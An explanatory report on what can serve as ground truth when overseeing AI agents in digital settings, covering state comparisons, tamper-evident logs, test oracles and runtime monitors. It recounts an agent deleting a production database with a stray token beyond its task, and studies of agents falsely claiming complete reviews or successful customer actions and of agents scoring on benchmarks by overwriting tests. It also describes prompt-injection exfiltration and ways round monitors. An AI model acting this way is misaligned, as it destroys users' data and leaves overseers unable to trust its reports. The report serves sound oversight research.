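# What plays the role of physical ground truth when overseeing AI agents in purely digital domains

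## What do sensors and physics give an overseer that software does not?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. An action is one step that can change something outside the model, such as a command, a database write or an email. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and the results it received. The environment's state is everything the digital environment stores at one moment, including files, records and settings. Businesses use agents to edit code, answer customers and manage accounts, often for long stretches without a person reading each step. The overseer is the person or program that has to check the agent's work.

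A check is meant to establish some fact, its ground truth, such as whether a refund went out or whether the deleted file was the right one. The overseer can seldom observe that fact directly, and so compares the action with something else, called a reference. For agents in purely digital work, the candidate references are the system's own records, formal specifications, trial runs in a copy, predicted consequences, replay of recorded runs, and human spot checks. A robot's overseer also has physical measurement. This section examines what that measurement contributes, before the report asks what could replace it.

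### Measurement and physical law

Suppose a robot is told to fetch a blue cup. Its grasping routine finishes and returns "success", but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, uses this case to distinguish four things an overseer might want to know about any command: whether the system accepted the request, whether execution terminated, whether the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect satisfies what the user intended. The routine's return value is enough to establish the first two, but only the camera can establish the third.

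The camera can do so because its image depends on light from the shelf, not on what the grasping routine reported. *Physical AI* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph on machines that act in the physical world, bases its evaluation method on the same separation, using commands to document what the system intended and measurements to establish what occurred. In its example of a robot moving a cup, the evaluator fixes the requirements before the trial (the correct cup, the target region, the permitted spillage, how long the cup must stand after release) and then collects evidence with several instruments. Force and touch sensors detect when a cup starts to slip, video identifies the stage of the task, and tracking equipment outside the robot checks the robot's own estimate of where things are.

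Such evidence is hard to fake because a system would have to move real objects or tamper with hardware in several places to produce false readings that agree across a camera, a force sensor and an outside tracker. The camera loses this protection if its feed passes through a program that the robot's controller can edit, because the controller could then falsify the feed in software. *Physical AI* gives a related warning that two estimates derived from the same sensor do not confirm each other.

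Physical law gives an overseer limits on what can happen, which no individual sensor reading contains. An arm with known motors can lift only so much and reach only so far, and a cup cannot get from the shelf to the table without crossing the space between them. *Physical AI* explains that a designer can use conservation relationships, symmetries and geometric constraints to rule out implausible predictions. These constraints work only within a certain range of conditions, and a wrong friction model produces systematic errors even when the underlying mechanics are sound.

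Even with sensors and physics, robots are not easy to oversee. Cameras don't measure contact forces. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of computer-using agents and robots, notes that physical evidence can be partial or late, and that a verifier may depend on the same evidence as the system it checks. The robotics roadmap reports that vision-language models tend to judge ambiguous images of robot tasks as showing success. Sensors also can't establish what the user intended. For example, a red cup in the target region passes every placement measurement, even if the user asked for the blue one.

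### What a digital environment has in place of sensors

Software is in several respects easier to oversee than the physical world. A program can often read the state exactly, while a robot must estimate it from noisy and partly blocked views. A program can also try actions in a disposable copy of the state, or restore an earlier version. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* credits much of the progress of coding agents to these abilities and lists their absence among the main difficulties of robotics, where a collision cannot be undone.

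*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats compilers, type checkers and runtime errors as the "deterministic sensors" of a digital agent, and argues that critiques by people or models should interpret the readings of these sensors, not replace them. The analogy is partly fair, because a type error remains even if the agent's final message describes the code as finished. But a compiler establishes only that a program is well formed, not that it is the program anybody wanted.

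A digital overseer cannot look up whether an action was authorised, wanted or correct, because the system does not store those facts. A database can record a $686 refund to the cent and have no field for whether the customer deserved it. Even permission tables record only what the system will accept from a given credential, which is narrower than whether an action was authorised and reflects an earlier decision that somebody may have made carelessly.

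Software also has no equivalent of the limited reach of a robot arm. The size of an action's effect doesn't depend on the effort it takes, and the command that deletes a scratch file may differ by only one identifier from the command that deletes a company's customer records. Access controls, quotas and type systems do impose limits, but people write those limits and can get them wrong.

These conveniences are mostly limited to sandboxes, which are isolated copies of an environment where actions can run without affecting the real one. Live websites and outside services mostly lack them. According to the roadmap, web and computer-use agents also face environments that change on their own, hide part of their state or don't allow actions to be undone. For example, when an agent books a flight, the overseer can't fully read or clone the airline's reservation system, and when an agent sends an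 email, the overseer can't unsend it. In such work, the overseer has no camera to observe the result, as with a robot, and no snapshot to restore, as with code in a sandbox.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of persistent storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the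 task and sent Railway a single deletion request. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't realise that it gave access to everything in the account.

The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds. After an interview with Crane, Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

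An overseer looking at this case has to ask separately what happened, what would happen if the action ran, and whether the action was permitted and wanted.

Even in software, where the state is in principle exactly readable, it can be hard to find out what happened. Railway received a request, authenticated it and removed the volume. Crane wrote that the backups had gone too, since Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the company had since recovered all the data and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. For more than thirty hours, the customer did not know whether his data still existed.

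The command's effect depended on facts that its text did not contain, above all which environment the identifier belonged to and what else the volume held. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging and had not checked either fact. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the same model wrote it afterward, when asked for reasons. The request that Railway received is much better evidence of what the agent did.

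Whether the deletion was permitted depended on which source one checked. The token allowed it, and Abdelwahab explains that the API honoured the request as it would have honoured one from a command line or an automated pipeline. The agent's instructions, as it quoted them in its own reply, ruled out destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so on a literal reading the rule did not cover a storage volume, though its purpose plainly did. Crane did not want the deletion, but no database recorded that.

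Sensors show a robot's overseer what happened, and physical law narrows down what a given action would do. Neither establishes what was wanted, for robots or for software. But knowing what was wanted matters far more in digital work, because so many digital harms are ordinary operations performed on the wrong object or by someone with no right to perform them.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced a version of this difficulty long before AI agents existed. A test runs a program on an input, and the tester then needs a way to decide whether the output is right. This is called a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden's 1978 work on program testing. More generally, an oracle is a procedure that uses a reference to judge an action or outcome. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as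 the challenge of distinguishing the desired, correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns "false". To confirm that this is correct, a tester needs a source for the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 about programs whose correct output is not easy to find, for instance because people wrote them to compute an answer that nobody had. She also observed that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. The testing site DevelopSense illustrates her point with the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. The cosine's range rules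 out some outputs just as the reach of a robot's arm rules out some positions, but few business rules have such a range.

Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four kinds. The table applies each of them to the PocketOS deletion.

| Kind of oracle | Where the verdict comes from | What it would have made of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A precise statement of intended behaviour | A violation under "never delete a volume unless the user asks"; no verdict under a rule that names only git commands |
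| Derived | Other artefacts, such as an earlier version, a second implementation or past runs | Suspicious, provided that earlier staging runs never deleted a volume |
| Implicit | Properties that almost any program should have, such as not crashing | Nothing wrong: the request succeeded without an error |
| Human | A person's judgement | A refusal, had anyone asked Crane |

The oracles in the implicit row take the least effort to use because they need no knowledge of the particular system. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) explains that this also limits them to catching a restricted, though egregious, class of bugs. They don't catch an agent deleting the wrong thing if the deletion runs without errors.

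Harman and colleagues also reject as "an unreasonable assumption" the idea, taken for granted in much of the testing literature, that each system has a single true oracle which testers have not written down yet. They trace the objection to a 1979 paper. Software engineering is partly a social process, so engineers may disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. At Meta, where the three worked on testing, the oracle for one user of a platform could contradict the oracle for another. Agents face similar conflicts daily, such as when a customer wants a refund that the shop's policy rules out but the manager would have allowed as an exception. Harman and colleagues deal with this by letting one party, such as the engineer who wrote a code change, decide what counts as correct. This works, but the standard is then that party's judgement rather than a fact, so an overseer should know who the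 party is.

If no single oracle exists, it makes sense to ask where a verdict's authority comes from. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or acted as one, and just over half reached their verdicts without any specification. In some of these, the authority was an earlier version of the program or a second implementation. In others, it was only what the model had learned in training, a source with no counterpart in the older taxonomy. The term "LLM as a judge" therefore describes how a verdict is produced without explaining why anyone should trust it. Mughal and Bilal argue, on conceptual grounds rather than from measured error rates, that an oracle is only as trustworthy as the source behind it. They concede that a defective specification can be a less trustworthy source than a well-tested second implementation.

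### How to count an oracle's mistakes

Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision. A check can miss a bad action or flag an acceptable one, and three rates measure these errors. Recall is the share of truly bad actions that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are truly bad.

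Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a check has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The check catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable ones. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real, so its precision is about 8%. Precision is this low because harmful actions are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions had been harmful, the same check would have caught 900 and raised 90 false alarms, for a precision of 91%. Precision measured on a test set full of failures is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where failures are rare.

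People stop reading alarms that are mostly false. Harman and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first fix a minimum precision, such as 80%, and then see how much recall they can get. In the example of the 10 harmful actions, 80% precision with 9 catches allows about two false alarms among 9,990 acceptable actions, a rate of roughly 0.02% instead of 1%. How many false alarms an overseer can tolerate depends on the consequences of each one. For robots that stop and reset after every alarm, the robotics roadmap cites an estimate that even an idealised failure detector can have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before the needless resets outweigh the savings.

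Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can look at every flagged action, while measuring recall requires knowing about the bad actions that nobody flagged. According to Harman and colleagues, recall can only be estimated, either by planting known faults and counting how many the check finds or by counting the faults that reach live use, which gives a lower bound on the misses.

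### Four tests of a reference

In lecture slides on test oracles, Gay (2016) lists the properties testers look for: low cost, accurate verdicts, and completeness (usefulness in many situations). Agents complicate testing because, unlike most programs under test, they can report on their own success and act on live accounts during the test. Four questions therefore matter in judging a reference: whether it tracks the right thing, how much it covers, whether the agent can influence it, and whether its verdict comes in time.

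A reference can be accurate but track the wrong fact. Railway's validity check correctly established that the token was genuine, but that was the wrong thing to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the right fact varies from run to run. It examined 44 runs in which a verifying step had approved something it should have rejected, and traced them to five kinds of origin, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 4 misread observations. Depending on the run, the verifier needed to check the source of a claimed fact, the environment state behind a belief, or whether the task was the one the user had set.

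A reference can be excellent even if its coverage is narrow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This measure is lenient, and it doesn't show whether the agent read the rest of the file, let alone understood it. It shows only whether any of the file's content reached the agent, but establishing that requires no judgement.

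That narrow measure showed why the agent's own account is a poor reference. Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report misled the user by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The files fitted within every model's context window, and no instruction pushed the agents to lie. The false claims hid real omissions, since runs that falsely claimed completeness missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file.

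Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same pattern in simulated customer service. In the airline and retail settings, the agent announced a success that the database contradicted in 45% and 47% of failed tasks. In a telecom setting, where the simulated user could check the state independently, the share was 3%. This suggests that independent checking discourages false reports, but only one setting had it, and that setting also differed from the others in other ways. Advani asks for more environments with independent checking before drawing a causal conclusion.

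Using a second model as the judge does not by itself remove the agent's influence. Advani had five language models judge the customer-service trajectories under several prompts, including one that supplied the full task specification. None exceeded an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and confident closing language pushed their verdicts towards "completed". The evidence a judge inspects makes a large difference. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared judging systems built on the same model, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A judge that read only the agent's response scored 0.65. Two judges that inspected the stored state scored 0.92, and one that inspected both state and trajectory and checked each claim against its source scored 0.96. Around 30% of the criteria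 in that comparison had failed, so the scores rank the judges but do not predict their precision where failures are one in a thousand.

The order of work can also make a check independent. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* describes Self-Grounded Verification, in which a model writes the criteria for completion before it sees the trajectory, so that a persuasive trajectory cannot influence the criteria. Its developers applied the method to both web agents and robots.

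A verdict on a draft document can wait until the next morning, but an action that nobody can fully undo needs one before it runs, and the PocketOS deletion left only nine seconds. Overseers can sometimes delay the action instead of reaching a verdict faster. Railway's dashboard already held volume deletions for 48 hours, while the API that the agent used deleted at once. After the incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to the API. With that delay in place, an overseer who read the log on Saturday morning could still have cancelled Friday's deletion.

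## Can the system's own records show what an agent did?

A system's stored state and the logs of the events that led to it are the closest thing an overseer in a digital domain has to a sensor. Neither depends on the agent's account of its work, provided the overseer reads them from the right place.

### Comparing the state before and after

An overseer can use stored state to check what an agent did by copying it before the agent starts and after it finishes, then comparing the changes with those the task should have produced. If the task was to cancel one hotel booking, the changes should be one updated status field and perhaps a cancellation fee. If nothing changed, the agent cancelled nothing, whatever it claims in its closing message. If a second booking was also cancelled, that is a side effect somebody should look at.

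In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes such checks automatically. When the conversation and the state comparison are both relevant to a requirement, the system relies on the state comparison, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The researchers added this rule after seeing automatically written checks accept runs in which the dialogue contradicted the database. In one customer-service task, a check written by an ordinary coding agent passed a run because the dialogue contained a date of birth, although the database held no record of identity verification.

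The overseer has to check a source that the agent cannot write to. This is difficult because the agent's job is to change the system's state. A record's value as evidence depends on what causes it to change. If a payment service adds a row each time it sends money, the row is a consequence of the payment. A notes field in which the agent types "refund issued" contains only the agent's own report.

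The checking program needs the same protection. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite its contents without the password. Zhang and colleagues cite a later exploit that scored 100% on three other coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. On those benchmarks, the official checker ran its tests in a container that the agent could modify, then accepted the output as valid.

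Zhu and colleagues also give three rules for the comparison itself. The expected state must include every outcome a successful run could reach. The comparison should also cover parts of the state the task should not change, so that it can reveal side effects. Finally, the expected change should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to produce it by accident.

On a live system, the difference also includes whatever customers, employees and scheduled jobs changed in the meantime. A benchmark avoids this by giving each run its own copy of the environment. Without such a copy, the overseer needs a log that records the credential used for each write.

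### An accurate record of a wrong refund

Suppose a customer buys a $198 coat, finds a torn seam and spends $14 posting the coat back. The shop refunds only the price when customers change their minds, but also refunds return postage when an item is faulty. The agent refunds $198 and reports success.

Before the run, the order's status was "delivered" and the total refunded was $0. Afterwards, the status was "refunded", the total was $198, and the payments table had one new row. Nothing else had changed. The database matched the agent's report, but the shop still owed the customer $14.

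The reading is accurate. The comparison would catch the mistake only if the expected effects included a $212 refund. Somebody has to derive that figure from the policy and the torn seam, which may appear only in the customer's message or in a photograph. An overseer who computes the expected refund from the order table gets $198 and passes the run.

The database also doesn't record everything the agent had to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that company policy, rather than the text of the task, can require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a refund and to report back afterwards. Only the conversation shows whether the agent did so. The shop's database also shows at most that the shop instructed a payment, while the customer's bank has the record of whether the money arrived.

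Benchmark developers avoid part of this difficulty by writing the correct end state in advance. Nobody writes one for each live refund, so Zhang and colleagues tested how well a language model could write the check from the task and the starting state alone. They measured agreement with official verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. On customer-service tasks their system scored 0.79, while the same model in seven ordinary coding tools scored between 0.16 and 0.73. The system's score fell to 0.47 when it had no library of policy rules to consult. The model could not infer the unstated duties from the task, so somebody still had to supply them.

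These scores may overstate the system's performance, since the researchers designed it on the same customer-service tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks they had not used for tuning, it scored 0.47. It typically erred by rejecting correct work, and its checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### How often outcome checkers are wrong

A benchmark's official checker is close to a best case for this method because it has a known right answer to compare against. Auditors have still found such checkers accepting wrong results and rejecting correct ones.

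Some checkers pass runs they should fail. In the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 38% of tasks ask for something the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The checker counts these tasks as solved if the database stays the same. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks this way, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

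Zhang and colleagues audited the successor, τ²-bench, by executing altered versions of the reference solutions to 146 airline and banking tasks. Some versions left out one step or changed one value slightly, and the checker should fail these near-misses. Others added a harmless read-only call, and the checker should pass them. The checker handled every version correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it failed a run that did nothing but caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, it could not distinguish a correct run from one that did nothing. It never failed a harmless variant. The 53% is recall on constructed errors, and recall on agents' real errors could be higher or lower. A human audit in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated tool use, also found that its database comparison erred only by accepting incorrect changes, which it did five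 times.

Other checkers err mainly by failing good runs. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. When an official rule-based checker passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the checkers failed 44% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the checker accepted "Acadia National Park" but not a full sentence containing the name.

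The twelve language-model judges in the same study tended to make the opposite error, passing runs that had failed. Under 70% of the runs they passed were real successes. One judge passed a run because the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter, when it had not. The judges used models from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks' verdict was wrong for 15.3% of the runs. In 10.7% the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken, for example because it asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. Because the sample contained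 only runs scored as failures, it can't show how often the benchmarks wrongly pass a run.

The errors varied with the type of checker. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses scripts to inspect the final state of a virtual machine. These scripts wrongly failed 8 of 57 runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the same scripts. Two annotators found no wrong passes but agreed on 34 wrong failures. In one, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not among the names the script allowed. In another, the agent had added a spreadsheet column in position D, but the script checked only column C.

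WorkArena's checkers read particular records and fields in business software. Dong and colleagues sampled 24 runs and found none that the checkers had wrongly marked as failures. This is encouraging, but a sample this small would fairly often contain no errors even if the true error rate were 10%. On WorkArena++, a harder set of multi-step tasks in the same software, Lù and colleagues found that the official checkers gave one agent a success rate of 8.1%, while experts put it at 18.4%.

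Much of this depends on how the developers write the list of expected effects. If the list is long and exact, the checker rejects legitimate alternatives such as column D, but if it is short, the checker accepts near-misses. When the list of changes is empty, an agent that does nothing passes.

The measured rates also depend on whose judgement the auditors treat as correct. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports wrong-pass rates above 20% for official checkers on three benchmarks, but measures them against another automatic verifier. It also disputes 8 of 30 success labels given by the experts in *AgentRewardBench*. Those experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that two of them labelled, so some apparent checker errors are disagreements about what success means.

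### Software tests as outcome checkers

For coding agents, the usual outcome checker is a test suite. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the best-known benchmark of this kind. The agent receives a code repository and a description of a real bug, and succeeds if its changes to the code pass a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Three developers reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 problems before release. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

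The strongest evidence against the tests is an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test file imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

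OpenAI selected problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) had serious flaws. Passing a flawed problem can itself be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task did not ask for.

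Tests also accept code that the project's own maintainers would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three repositories reviewed 296 patches from AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Their reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the bug. The tests were not meant to measure style, so not every rejection shows a fault in the tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work.

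METR found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had rejected one. Even when a test is unfair, the patch it rejects may be bad.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human judgement marked 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 34.1%. The faults again included tests that were too strict and tests that passed incomplete fixes.

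### Logs that reveal tampering

A system's final state does not show how the agent got there, even when the checker reads it correctly. For example, it may not show who approved a refund, and a confidential file is unchanged after an agent reads it and sends the contents elsewhere. To answer such questions, the overseer needs a log and has to know that nobody has edited it.

Tamper-evident logs use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 5 records a refund of $198 and somebody changes it to $212. The hash of entry 5 no longer matches the hash stored in entry 6. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite entry 6 and every entry after it, because each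 rewrite breaks the link to the next entry. If the logging program also signs each entry with a secret key, the forger needs that key too. Anyone who has it can rebuild the whole chain, so the key has to stay out of the agent's reach.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines such a log with a record of permissions. A contract sets what the agent may do and for how long, and a program called the gateway allows or refuses each proposed action under that contract. A recorder writes the log. A validator then checks that all the records are well formed and that five conditions hold.

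| Condition | What the validator checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid start | A signed approval, under a contract in force at the time, precedes every action that has an effect | The contract may allow harmful actions |
| Scope | Each such action has a signed gateway approval that covers it | The approved action may be unwise in this case |
| No effect after refusal | The log contains no effect that follows from a refused action | An effect may be missing from the log |
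| Unbroken history | Each entry has the previous entry's hash and the recorder's signature, in the right order | The entry may faithfully record a mistake |
| Matching inputs | The declared inputs, such as the model version and the tools' responses, match the stored ones | The action may have depended on an undeclared input |

Together, these conditions establish that the recorded actions had permission and that the record is unaltered. Someone can also use the stored inputs to re-execute the run later. In the coat example, the $198 refund could meet every condition. Rhodes and Kang explicitly acknowledge that a contract permitting harmful actions leads to harmful runs that pass validation.

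The scheme assumes that the log is complete, which the validator cannot check. Rhodes and Kang prove an upper bound on the chance that a run passes validation but still violates the scheme's intended guarantees. The bound is the sum of the chance of breaking the cryptography, which is negligible, and three terms for deployment failures: an effect that never reached the log, an undeclared input, and a faulty clock. Mathematics alone cannot make those three terms small. The bound also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

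They do show how to make the log complete. A single component must hold all the credentials that can change anything, and it must get a sealed receipt from the recorder before each change. One leaked credential defeats this arrangement, because an agent that finds a stray access token, as one did in the PocketOS case, can act without leaving an entry.

In a prototype on one machine, the scheme added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. In 10,000 trials of each attack, the validator rejected every log the researchers had tampered with and every run that had bypassed the gateway. It accepted all unmodified logs. Rhodes and Kang note that these rejections follow from the design, so the trials confirm that the program works as intended but do not measure its resistance to a capable attacker.

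An overseer can also read too much into an authentic log entry. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, checked for one type of database attack by searching the database log for the command "SLEEP". Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, whether or not the database executed it, and that this inflated scores by 32.5%.

### Approvals that outlive the facts

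A record can be accurate when somebody reads it and wrong by the time an agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review. The log still contains a valid approval, but it was based on the earlier estimate.

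Their remedy is to store with each approval everything it depended on, including the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the version of the policy. When a new log entry changes any of these, the controller cancels the permission to act and decides again. It checks once more immediately before the payment instruction, and no relevant change may enter the log between the two. Changing the amount back to $4,800 does not restore the old approval.

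Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 hand-written cases, each a fixed sequence of events with no live agent. They compared it with a controller that judges each proposal only once. In 15 cases a later event invalidated an approval. The comparison controller identified none of these, while the new controller identified all 15, stopping 14 actions in advance and arranging compensation for one that had already taken effect. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 had an external effect under the comparison controller and one did under the new controller. The new controller made more work for people, who had to deal with 14 of the 43 proposed actions instead of 5. It also held up one of the 15 cases that contained no failure.

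A scripted test of this size can show that the program follows its own rules, and a single missed case would have exposed a fault. It cannot show how often approvals go stale in practice, because the researchers decided how many of the 42 would. It also does not show that the design beats a simpler one. The comparison controller could not have caught a stale approval, but a plain check of the amount just before payment would have stopped the $7,200 claim. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge both points. Unlike a plain check, their design records which approval the payment relied on and whether later events had made it stale.

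Even an ideal check can miss a change in the facts. In the case that needed compensation, the facts changed after the controller had released the action but before the outside system had completed it. The controller also cannot cancel an action in response to news that has not yet reached the log.

The controller also has to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, a policy that cancelled an approval whenever anything in the case changed forced 74 repeat decisions. A selective policy, which cancelled an approval only when something it depended on changed, forced none. But the researchers had supplied the list of dependencies. If the list for an insurance approval omits the inspection report, the approval stays in force even when a new report gives strong grounds for withdrawing it.

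## How does a formal specification decide whether an action is allowed?

A log records an agent's actions only after they happen. To stop an action beforehand, an overseer needs a reference to check the proposed action against. One such reference is a specification, a precise, machine-checkable statement of what an agent may or must do. A monitor is a program that watches actions as they happen and checks them against a specification or another reference.

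### From a tool call to a verdict

The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and holds each call before it takes effect. It first translates the call into a typed event, a standard record that rules can refer to. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose events have four fields: the kind of action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a short extract of its output. An agent might delete a storage volume through a dedicated tool, a command-line program or a raw web request, and the monitor should turn all three into the same event. A rule about deletions won't apply to a call that the monitor fails to recognise as a deletion.

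The monitor then adds the event to the history of the run, along with any outside facts that the rules mention, such as the user's role or which files are confidential. It checks the rules against this record and responds. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In its example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a substitute action, or send the problem back to the model for a new proposal.

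Unlike a language model judge, such a monitor always gives the same verdict for the same events, facts and rules. An agent's confident closing message doesn't affect the verdict unless one of the rules uses a language model.

### Rules about single actions, order and information flow

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,361 requirements in the instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular software projects. A single event was enough to decide whether an agent had complied with 29% of these, such as "Never push to main directly." A further 16% depended on several events, such as "Run the full test suite before committing," and 81% of the projects had at least one requirement of this kind. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, which no system event reveals. Language models labelled the requirements,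 and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

Checking a rule about order requires memory, though often very little. Zheng and colleagues' version of the test-suite rule blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file, because code that passed earlier may fail after an edit. The monitor only has to store whether this condition currently holds, and it updates that value whenever the agent edits a source file or runs the tests.

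A rule about information flow has to track where data went. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarising a supplier's document that contains a prompt injection, which is text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to email the contents to the attacker. Reading the document, reading the file and sending an email can each be legitimate. The paper's monitor, FORGE, labels the document as untrusted and the file as sensitive, then passes both labels on to every event that may depend on them. It blocks any email with both labels from going to an outside address.

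### Why a monitor can enforce "never" but not "eventually"

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. If a rule forbids deleting a production volume without approval, an agent that does so has broken the rule, whatever it does next. A monitor that holds each action before it runs can catch the violation at that step.

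"The agent must eventually send every refund it promises" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite history can refute this requirement, so the monitor can never report a violation. Even after ten days without a refund, the agent might still send it in the next step. A finite history can refute a "never" requirement but can't confirm it, because the bad action may still happen later.

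In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except serve that customer, but if the seller stops, the monitor can't make it deliver.

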